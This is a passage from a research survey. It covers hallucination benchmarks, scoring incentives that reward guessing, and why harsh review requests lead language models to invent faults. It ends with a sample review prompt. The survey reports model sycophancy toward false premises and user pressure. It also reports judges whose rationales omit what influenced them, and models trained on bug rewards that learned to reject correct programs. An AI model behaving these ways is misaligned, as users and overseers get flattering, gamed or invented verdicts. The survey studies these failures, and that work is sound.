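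The second benchmark measures guessing more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models answer from memory, without web search. The main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the t = 0.5 rule from the table of penalties. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

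wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

With this formula, the hallucination rate can rise while the number of errors falls. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, so its hallucination rate is 50%. Its successor gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 5, so its rate is 75%. Measured as a share of the answers given, which is closer to HalluHard's method, the error rate falls from 33% to 16%. A 30% on HalluHard is therefore not comparable to a 30% on AA-Omniscience.

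GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Together, these figures mean it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after are not comparable. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. With these estimates, the two models can be scored under other penalties:

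| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 59 | 68 |
| 1 (net score) | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable scores higher than the other model if errors carry no penalty, and much lower if they carry a large one. The last two rows are hypothetical because either model might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

### How much do scores shape models?

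The incentive argument has two steps, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. The first step is that rewarding a model only for right answers makes it guess. Shi and colleagues' experiment supports this, since refusals fell sharply under such a reward and returned when some training problems rewarded "I don't know".

The second step is that public benchmarks determine what companies reward. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but the survey of ten benchmarks shows only how the tests grade answers, not how companies train models.

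Some evidence suggests that the pressure to guess is weaker than the argument implies. All the major companies face the same leaderboards, yet their models differ greatly in how readily they guess. When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Later, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A company can evidently choose caution and still compete. OLMo 3 also abstained more after preference training, and slightly more again after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Pretraining alone produces guessing, so scoring need not be what starts it, and benchmarks might only weaken the incentive to remove it.

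Another objection is that abstaining can deprive users of useful answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is 46 or less, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, 20 points below Fable. Somebody who can check an answer in a few seconds may prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from an error depends on the situation: a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the stakes in each question. Ordinary users seldom do that, so a developer still has to choose a default.

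Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out other useful replies. A model can give its best guess and say that it is unsure, omit a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. The 2025 paper acknowledges this, but to reward such replies, a grader would have to judge how much doubt each one expressed.

### Changes since 2025

Independent evaluators have begun to penalise hallucination. The clearest case is AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after the first version of Kalai and colleagues' paper. In that version, they quoted a remark from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), included AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality.

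Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA. Its latest version gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement, so a model can now lose all credit for a task by inventing a claim it didn't need. But if a document can't earn credit without a particular fact, leaving the fact out also scores zero, so guessing is still more likely to earn credit.

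These add to the older accuracy benchmarks, which remain in wide use. The Nature paper, published in April 2026, still found that most popular evaluations favour guessing. Public benchmarks are also weak evidence of the rewards that companies use in training. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Any penalty for wrong answers would fit that ranking, so the guidance doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 10% confident or only when it is at least 90% confident.

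## How the wording of a harsh request changes the answer

Training and scoring affect how readily a model reports faults before a user types anything, and the wording of the request can then change the answer again. A request for harsh criticism usually combines several features that may have different effects. Three requests about the correct function `largest` separate them:

- "List the errors in this function."
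- "A missed error here would cost us a fortune. Does this function have one?"
- "You are a merciless reviewer. Does this function have an error?"

The first request is polite but assumes there are errors. The second allows the answer "no" but gives the model a reason to report even weak suspicions. The third also allows "no" but asks the model to play a character who rarely gives that answer.

### Three explanations

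One explanation for invented faults is that a request that presupposes errors leads the model to name some without first checking whether there are any. If so, "list the errors" should produce more invented faults than "are there any errors?", whatever the tone, and a model should often be able to identify its own complaint as false when asked about it separately.

The request could instead make the model report faults on weaker evidence. In that case, it should report more real faults as well as more false ones. A warning about the consequences of missing a fault should also have much the same effect as a severe tone.

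The model might also imitate the form of a severe review. Such reviews typically contain a blunt verdict and a list of serious defects, so a model imitating one would list defects whether or not the work has them. If so, good work should receive about as many complaints as bad work, and a model told to act as a merciless critic should report nonexistent errors even when the user asks an open question.

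The explanations overlap. "List the errors" could lower the model's threshold for reporting an error by giving it a reason to expect errors, and a model playing a severe critic may report faults on weaker evidence. The threshold explanation describes how verdicts change and the other two suggest reasons for the change, so an experiment can show that the threshold moved without identifying the cause.

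### Going along with a false premise

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models correct false premises. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, includes 200 questions in which the user assumes something false. When a model failed to point out the false premise, the researchers asked it directly whether the premise was true or false. The models answered "false" in 51% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model. The paper calls these figures shares "of models", but they appear to be shares of the premises that each model had failed to correct.

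Hong and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge and accepted the premises out of sycophancy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model that guessed would be right half the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly at the rest, its score is

k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 51% then implies that the model knew only 2% of the answers, and a score of 75% implies that it knew 50%. Also, all the premises were false, so a model that tends to answer "false" would score well without knowing anything.

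*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in five languages. In the prompts, a user asks whether the statement is true, a student asks for study resources about it, or a professor asks for academic papers about it. The models generally objected less when the false statement was part of a request for something else, though the gap was smallest for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Across all seven models and five languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained at least some objection.

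In 29.4% of the replies to students and professors, the models both disputed the statement and affirmed it. They objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to solve the problem. In SYCON Bench, the user keeps defending the false premise, and the score is roughly the number of turns, out of five, for which the model keeps correcting it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.21, compared with 2.88 for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 2.98, compared with 2.92 for GPT-4o. These differences are small, and the models also differ in other ways. *Pushback in a Haystack* shows that the problem persists in some recent reasoning models, but its main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

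A model can go along with a premise without trying to please anyone. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes between yielding to social pressure and reasoning from a false presupposition in the question. In a code review, a model that has accepted such a presupposition might consider only which line contains the error, and never whether there is one. Telling it that the user welcomes disagreement might then do little good.

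Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how much answers depend on the way users express their assumptions. They added a remark to each question that pushed the model either toward a particular answer or away from it, then calculated

S = log₁₀ [(P(answer | pushed toward it) + τ) / (P(answer | pushed away from it) + τ)]

The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the remarks made no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the model gave the answer about twice as often when pushed toward it.

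The scores were mostly positive for six models on moral disputes, choices between two answers and debate topics. They were generally higher when the user sounded more certain, and commands were the most consistent trigger. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two answers, its score for commands rose from 0.28 when the user sounded unsure to 1.83 when the user sounded certain. At 1.83, the model was about 68 times as likely to give the answer when the user pushed it toward that answer. When the user worded the remark as a question, the score stayed close to zero.

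The highest score, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, exaggerates the effect. With 500 questions, a score can exceed about 2.7 only if the model never gave the answer when pushed away from it, and its size then depends mostly on the choice of τ.

Harsh requests are often confident commands, such as "Find what's wrong with this", so they resemble the wording that influenced these models most. But Bhalla and Gligorić tested one-word answers on matters of opinion, where a model can agree with the user without saying anything false. The effect also wasn't universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move slightly away from the user's view on debate topics. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse.

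An example in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) is closer to invented criticism. Two LLM judges checked whether a program had correctly moved 200 rows of data into a database, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work. That judge failed the program with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. The false note outweighed evidence the judge had gathered itself. This single case doesn't show how often that happens.

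Amplifying the H-Neurons also made models accept more false premises, which fits the presupposition explanation. However, none of these experiments compares "list the errors" with "are there any errors?" for work that has no errors.

### Lowering the threshold

In signal detection theory, how well a reviewer can tell faulty work from correct work is separate from how readily it reports a fault. Suppose the strength *s* of the evidence against each program follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct programs and on d′ for faulty ones. The distance between the two centres, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The larger it is, the less the curves overlap.

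The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative criterion means that the reviewer reports faults on weaker evidence than the midpoint. Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty programs rejected, and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

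Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.7%) is about 2.

The table applies these formulas to Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on HumanEval in Jin and Chen's experiment.

| | Verdict-only prompt | Repair prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.67 | −1.07 |

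The criterion fell by 0.40, so Claude rejected programs on weaker evidence. Sensitivity seems to have risen too, but this may be noise. Claude missed four of the 164 faulty programs with the first prompt and one with the second. A change in the criterion alone, large enough to produce the new false-alarm rate, would predict two misses. The apparent improvement in sensitivity therefore depends on a single program, while false alarms rose from 43 to 59.

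The theory also shows why a lower threshold is hard to explain. If *p* is the share of programs that are faulty, the best criterion satisfies

c × d′ = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Half the programs in the experiment were faulty. Claude's criterion under the verdict-only prompt would have been the best choice if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm, or if the two errors were equally bad but about 85% of the programs were faulty. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell whether a model is reacting to how bad misses are or to an expectation that the work is faulty.

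The repair prompt gives little support to the presupposition explanation, because it lets the model answer "yes", the program is correct. But two of its three steps apply only after a "no", so a "yes" leaves most of the steps blank. This could make the model more likely to reject the program even without being told that it is wrong, much as the imitation explanation predicts.

Models can also differ in sensitivity. In Mahmud's tests of hardware review, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected two of 114 correct designs and accepted four of 114 faulty ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.9. GPT-4.1 rejected 67 correct designs and accepted two faulty ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.9. GPT-4.1 missed slightly fewer faults because it rejected designs much more readily, whether or not they were faulty.

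### Alarming language in security reviews

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested several kinds of wording separately. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts, keeping the code the same while changing the instruction. In one pair of prompts, they mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage that missing vulnerable code could cause. In another, they told the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to "identify potential violations" of them.

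The table gives averages across the eight models, calculated from their individual results.

| Instruction | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 65% |
| Benefit of recognising safe code | 44% | 40% |
| Cost of missing vulnerable code | 69% | 66% |
| Verify that the code follows guidelines | 65% | 66% |
| Identify potential violations | 85% | 85% |

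The warning about missed vulnerabilities barely changed the averages, which is evidence against the simple explanation that alarming language makes models invent faults. Asking models to look for violations had a much larger effect, increasing detections by 16 percentage points and false alarms by about 20.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with preventing breaches, so a warning about breaches adds little. The benefit of recognising safe code may be less familiar, which could explain why mentioning it had such a large effect. If so, a similar warning about missed flaws might have more effect on a review of an essay or a business plan, where models are less likely to associate a missed flaw with disaster.

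The warning's effect also varied between models, so the averages may not apply to a particular one. The warning raised DeepSeek V3.1's false alarm rate from 27.9% to 40.2% and its detection rate from 32.6% to 40.3%. It lowered Mistral Small 3's false alarm rate from 83.1% to 69.9% and hardly changed its detection rate.

Asking a model to identify violations can suggest that the code contains some, but it also sets a broader task. Code can break a guideline without being exploitable, so some of the extra flags may describe real departures from good practice. The models still had to answer whether the code was vulnerable, and for the safe functions the correct answer was "no".

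Across all the wordings, including some that described the code's author or an earlier scan, the false alarm rate changed by almost exactly as much as the detection rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less willing to flag code. But these models could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. If a reviewer can't tell them apart at all, any change in its threshold for flagging code must change both rates equally, so the close match doesn't show how wording would affect a more capable reviewer. Claude's sensitivity on HumanEval was much higher, and there the longer prompt added 16 false alarms and three detections.

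The researchers also read some of the explanations. GPT-5.2 flagged more code when told that a principal security engineer had written it, the opposite of what most of the models did. With this description, it changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine functions that were in fact vulnerable. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine, was partly right about two others and was clearly wrong about five. In one case, duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a pointer error that didn't exist.

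Telling a model that the code is faulty can also increase false alarms. When the prompt included a "vulnerable" verdict from an earlier scan, Llama 3.3 flagged 68% of the safe functions, up from 49% with the neutral prompt. GPT-5.2's rate, however, fell from 86% to 78%. The presupposition explanation predicts Llama's behaviour but not GPT-5.2's.

*Context Over Content* (2026) also found that adding one sentence about consequences to the instructions for LLM judges made them more lenient toward the same responses. Raising the stakes can therefore have no average effect or even reduce criticism, depending on the task and whose interests are at stake.

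A model's explanation of its answer does not reliably show whether the wording influenced it. In *Context Over Content*, the judges' written reasoning did not mention the added sentence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise finds that judges favour answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, but almost never mention these labels in their rationales. A review that cites only the code may still have been harsher because of the request's wording.

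### Playing the severe critic

The imitation explanation has the least direct evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an undated post on a University of Idaho website, Overton describes a small trial of a "harsh" judge. Four models had explained whether texts expressed positive, neutral or negative feelings. Overton took 400 observations and had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as fluency and coherence. For the harsh version, he added three lines telling the judge to be an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator".

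The average ratings of the four models fell by about 0.15 to 0.25 points, and the scores became more spread out. Overton considers this an improvement on the earlier ratings, which he thought were too kind to reveal subtle flaws. But the judge could have spread out its scores by noticing real flaws or by inventing them. The test included no correct ratings for comparison and no set of faultless explanations, and nobody checked the judge's reasons.

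The harsh ratings didn't clearly separate strong models from weak ones. Command A had done best on the original task, and Overton included Gemma 3 as a weaker model for comparison. Command A's average rating was 4.53 with the first prompt and 4.39 with the harsh one, while Gemma 3's was 4.52 and then 4.34. GPT-OSS, which rated its own explanations as well as the others, fell from almost level with the top model to last. Its average coherence rating dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. Overton calls it a high-performing model, so the drop may reflect an overreaction to the harsh prompt. However, a model can classify feelings well and explain its answers badly, so the ratings need not match performance on the task.

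Both versions also told the judge to be "very critical" and not to find faults where there were none. The trial therefore compares a critical prompt with a harsher one. An ordinary request to "tear this apart" lacks the instruction not to find nonexistent faults, so it might produce more invented ones.

A brief search found no controlled experiment comparing severe and neutral wording in open-ended reviews of faultless work. Laddha and colleagues' test of a "Strict" persona comes closest, since many of the answers under review were correct. But the persona's effect varied between models. The judges also had the reference answer, so the test shows little about a reviewer looking for faults without one.

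The role of critic doesn't by itself make a model invent objections, and a model in that role can even be too agreeable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. In every pairing of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to right ones, though this comparison uses counts of errors and so partly depends on how many proposed answers were wrong. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had accepted the proposer's way of looking at the problem without checking it.

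The same change to a request can also affect models differently. Zubeldia and colleagues found that with a more structured review prompt, the share of complaints about faultless astrophysics papers that were clearly false fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. The comparison didn't test harsh wording, but the results suggest that a harsh request that works well with one model may not work with another.

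An experiment with correct and buggy versions of the same programs could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers would independently vary whether the request assumes there are errors, whether it warns about the consequences of missing one, and whether it assigns a merciless persona. If false alarms rose mainly when the request assumed errors, presupposition would be the better explanation. If the persona produced similar complaints about correct and buggy programs, imitation would be more likely. Researchers would also need to test several wordings of each request, or they might mistake the effect of one phrase for the effect of severity.

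### When harsh wording helps

A harsh request is most useful when the reviewer would otherwise be too lenient. Two hypothetical reviewers in the signal detection model illustrate how much the starting threshold matters. Each has a sensitivity of 2.6 and reviews 1,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty. A harsh request lowers each reviewer's threshold by one standard deviation.

| Reviewer | Faulty functions flagged, before → after | Correct functions flagged, before → after | Extra false alarms per extra bug |
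|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 54 → 86 | 6 → 60 | about 2 |
| Already strict | 98 → almost 100 | 278 → 622 | about 200 |

The harsh request leads the lenient reviewer to find 32 more bugs and raise about 55 more false alarms, a trade-off that is probably worthwhile. The strict reviewer was already finding nearly all the bugs, so the harsh request mostly adds false alarms. Both kinds of reviewer exist. GPT-4-turbo was lenient with faulty Java functions in Crupi and colleagues' study, whereas many of Jin and Chen's results resemble the strict reviewer's.

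People may ask for harsh criticism to avoid undue praise. A model that calls a weak essay "excellent" may have detected its problems but left them out because the user seemed proud of it. A harsh request removes that reason, so the model can report a contradiction or an unsupported claim that it would otherwise have omitted. This helps with problems the model can already detect, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge, such as whether a specialised theorem applies.

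*ProofCouncil* (2026), a system in which several AI components work on open mathematical problems, shows the benefits and drawbacks of using a critic. Its critic helped keep wrong proofs from being accepted on almost all the problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier discussion accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic without that history rejected every one. The human referees also found that solution incomplete. On another problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees judged it correct, with only minor revisions needed.

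## What reduces invented criticism, and at what cost

Rewording a request often changes only how willing a model is to report faults, so false alarms fall as misses rise, or the reverse. To reduce one without increasing the other, a remedy has to help the reviewer tell good work from bad. Running a program can help because it gives the reviewer evidence that reading the code doesn't.

### Running the code

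Jin and Chen built a filter that uses a model's proposed repair to test its complaint. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the tests that came with the task and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four possible results:

| Original program | Model's fix | Likely explanation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
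| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke a working program | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The model found a real fault and fixed it | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the original tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, reject |

Suppose a model rejects `largest` for supposedly skipping the first element and rewrites the loop to start there. The new loop compares the first element with itself and then continues as before. Both versions give the same answer for every list, so the filter overturns the rejection. If the model instead changed the first line to `best = 0`, its version would wrongly return 0 for a list of negative numbers. The filter would overturn that rejection too, because only the original works.

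The table shows average rates for the five models under the repair prompt, with and without the filter.

| Collection | False alarms, before → after | Misses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The rates before filtering come from a separate trial of the filter, so they differ from those in Jin and Chen's main results. The miss rate rose for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it fell slightly on two collections. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it can't have caused that fall. The before and after figures may therefore come from different runs.

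Even with the filter, many flags would be false if most of the code were correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on HumanEval, the filter would raise the share of flags that are correct from 19% to 55%. With GPT-4o's rates on MBPP, the share would rise from 11% to only 22%.

The filter's main limitation is that it needs good tests. Anyone who already has a thorough set could run the original program on it and ignore the model's opinion. All the correct programs should pass the original tests, so the remaining false alarms probably come from mistaken extra tests or from rejections without a usable fix. Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with only GPT-4o's tests, as it would have to when someone is reviewing untested code.

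One part of the method doesn't require knowing the right answers. A reviewer can run the original and the fixed version on many inputs and see whether their outputs ever differ. If they never do, either the reported fault isn't real or the fix doesn't remove it.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The models could run commands and write their own tests. The prompt told them to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to give any remarks about style or performance as feedback. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

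The models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%), but they accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 (59%). More effort reduced the misses. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. The wrong changes had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, which made them unusually hard to catch, so the models would probably miss simpler bugs less often.

The experiment had no comparison group without tools or with a looser prompt, so the low false-alarm rate could come from running code, the strict grounds for rejection or better models. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which develops an AI tool for reviewing code changes. If one change in six were wrong, as in the larger collection of Django changes, about half of the rejections would still be false alarms.

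Tests can also require details that the original request didn't specify. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their data, they found seven changes that had failed only for this reason, such as a test requiring a particular name for a helper function, and relabelled them as correct. The same problem may affect 32 of the 55 changes that they still counted as wrong, so some of the apparent misses may be reasonable acceptances.

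### Checking each complaint a second time

An essay or a contract can't be run like code to test for faults, but a model can check each reported fault in a separate pass. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a related task in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They had GPT-4o label about 3,000 emails by theme, for example whether the writer was judging the quality of a software project's mentors. For each of six themes, a researcher then checked 60 emails that GPT-4o had said fit the theme. The share it had labeled wrongly ranged from 8% to more than half, depending on the theme.

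For the four themes with the most errors, GPT-4o reviewed each positive label and the reason it had originally given. It was instructed to remove a label only if no part of that reason held up. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Theme | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 of 60 | 5 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
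| Technology and market | 28 of 60 | 7 of 37 | 2 of 32 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 of 60 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 44 |
| Policy compliance | 12 of 60 | 5 of 53 | 0 of 48 |

Overall, the second pass removed 67 of the 88 wrong labels and 12 of the 152 correct ones. The loss was greatest for mentor engagement, where it removed a quarter of the correct labels. In a code review, that would mean discarding a quarter of the real bugs the first pass had found.

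These results may overstate the improvement, because Dunivin and colleagues wrote the second-pass instructions after studying the errors in the same labels. However, F1 scores also rose for all four themes, by 0.04 to 0.25, in an evaluation that included 150 newly sampled passages.

The second reviewer invented errors too. It tended to reject a label over one bad reason even when another reason was valid. The researchers added a rule against this and repeated it in capital letters, but the model still sometimes broke it.

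Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe what happens when real faults are rare. MagicSchool AI makes AI tools for schools and uses LLM judges to check their output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or unearned praise. Over six months the judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, so that figure isn't a false-alarm rate. But when the team examined the 4,002 flags that 21 of the judges had raised on 2,482 test cases, only 24 identified real failures.

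This is hard to avoid because those 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases. Even if each had a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would have raised about 520 false flags, 12 times the 43 real ones the improved system found.

The team chose the best model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. It also ran most of the judges several times on each case and raised a flag only if every run reported a failure. After these changes, 43 of the 88 flags were real (49%), up from 0.6% before.

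To check for misses, the team wrote 570 examples of obvious failures. The new system caught all of them, while one of the old judges had caught only 73% of its examples. The team left out borderline cases, so it's unknown how many subtler failures the new system misses. The team also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the system may raise more false flags on new material.

Requiring the same judge to fail an answer three times instead of once cut the number of flags by only about 40% on average across three judges. If the false flags were random, nearly all of them would have disappeared, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good answers on each run would flag only 0.0008% of them three times in a row. Most of the false alarms must therefore have been repeatable mistakes. Requiring three failing verdicts can also increase misses. A judge that catches 90% of real failures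 on each run, with random misses, will catch only 0.9³, or about 73%, three times in a row.

Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions caused most of the improvement, though they did not test each change separately. Some of those instructions would suit code poorly. For example, six of the judges now pass an answer unless the failure dominates it, which makes sense for excessive praise, but a single wrong character can break a program.

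A second pass can also filter warnings from ordinary software. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models on warnings from static analysers, which look for bugs without running the code. The best method classified 93–94% of the warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people would still need to check some of them.

Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that one will notice a mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, including reviewers whose job was to refute such claims. A single practical test then showed that the flaw didn't exist.

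### Asking for evidence

A reviewer can also ask for evidence in the first review, which takes less work than a second pass. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested two prompts of this kind, both of which put the analysis before the verdict. In the checklist prompt, they told the model to list everything the code had to do and check the code against each item. In the comparison prompt, they told it to describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two.

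They tested the prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Across the nine combinations of model and collection, the average false-alarm rate was 34% with the verdict-only prompt, 29% with the checklist and 23% with the comparison. The comparison prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. But the checklist raised GPT-4o's rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%, perhaps because a list of requirements gives a model more chances to find one that the code seems to violate.

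The experiment included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether these gains came with more missed errors. A prompt that made a model accept every program would have had a perfect score.

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) did include faulty examples. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as an overly long function. The researchers told two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, that the code was clean, using phrases such as "I am 100% confident". The models then missed most of the smells, and in some tests all of them.

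The evidence-guided prompt warned the model that the user's comment was unverified. It also told the model to check for a list of visible signs of the smell and base its verdict on how many it found. When looking for classes that do too much, Qwen found 56% of the real examples with this prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the reassuring prompts.

The evidence-guided prompt reduced misses, but the models still invented faults. Depending on the smell and the model, between 26% and 82% of the smells they reported were false. Qwen did worst on data classes, which hold data but do little with it. Only 18% of the ones it reported were real, and about 18% of all the samples contained a smell, so it did about as well as random guessing. For that smell, the prompt seems to have made Qwen more likely to report faults without making it better at recognising them.

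Fahad and colleagues tested only false reassurance. They didn't tell the models that clean code was terrible, which would have been closer to a harsh-critique prompt. The evidence-guided prompt also combined a warning, a checklist and a scoring rule, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Other suggestions are more specific. In their later paper, Jin and Chen propose making the model cite the exact part of the requirement that the code breaks and give an input that causes the failure. Guttenbeil tells models to quote the passage they are criticising. Neither source reports a test of these instructions.

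A quotation makes a complaint easier to check, but it doesn't make the complaint true. A model could correctly quote the line `for n in numbers[1:]` and still falsely claim that `largest` ignores the first element. A counterexample is harder to fake, because a reader can run `largest` on 9, 4, 2 and see whether it returns 9. The benefit comes mainly from running the counterexample, and asking for one may not stop a model from inventing faults. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had to supply a counterexample with every bug they reported, and they still learned to reject about half of the correct programs when the reward for real bugs was large.

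### Permission to find nothing

Guttenbeil also recommends telling the model that reporting no genuine weakness is acceptable and better than inventing one. He says this helps but is "still not perfect". A search for controlled tests of this advice found none.

Indirect evidence suggests that allowing a model to report no faults isn't enough. Jin and Chen's prompts always allowed that answer, and the models still rejected many correct programs. Guttenbeil's wording goes further by telling the model to prefer "no weakness" to an invented one.

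The closest test of that idea is Shahriar and colleagues' prompt about the benefit of recognising safe code, which reduced detections of real faults as much as false alarms. A more capable reviewer might miss fewer real faults, but the result is a reason to measure how many are missed before adopting such an instruction.

Adding "do not be sycophantic" to a prompt can backfire, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that it helped least when the user sounded most certain.

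Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by giving the models ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy score then fell to 0.07 or less when the user sounded fairly or very certain, which means the user's assumption made the model at most about 17% more likely to give a particular answer. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with the user, did so even more.

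In a review, the equivalent would be to have the model consider what it would say if the user had called the work excellent. None of these studies tested this on criticism, and a model that overcorrected might start defending bad work.

### A severe request, rewritten

Suppose a programmer's original request is "Tear this function apart and list everything wrong with it." The following version is just as demanding, but it doesn't presuppose a fault:

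```
Review this function against the requirement below. Be severe.
Report every real fault, and don't soften your conclusions.

The function may be correct. If you find no fault, say
"no fault found". I prefer that to an invented fault.

A request for code review can ask the model to quote, for each possible fault, the line and the part of the requirement it breaks. It can also ask for an input, the output the requirement calls for, and the output the model expects from the function. If the model can run code, the request can ask it to run the function on that input.

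List a fault as "confirmed" only if a run shows the failure.
List anything else as "suspected" and say how to check it.
Keep matters of taste in a separate list.
```

The separate list of suspicions is meant to reduce missed bugs. Some real bugs are hard to reproduce, and a prompt that allowed only confirmed faults would exclude them.

No study has tested the whole prompt, and the evidence for its parts varies:

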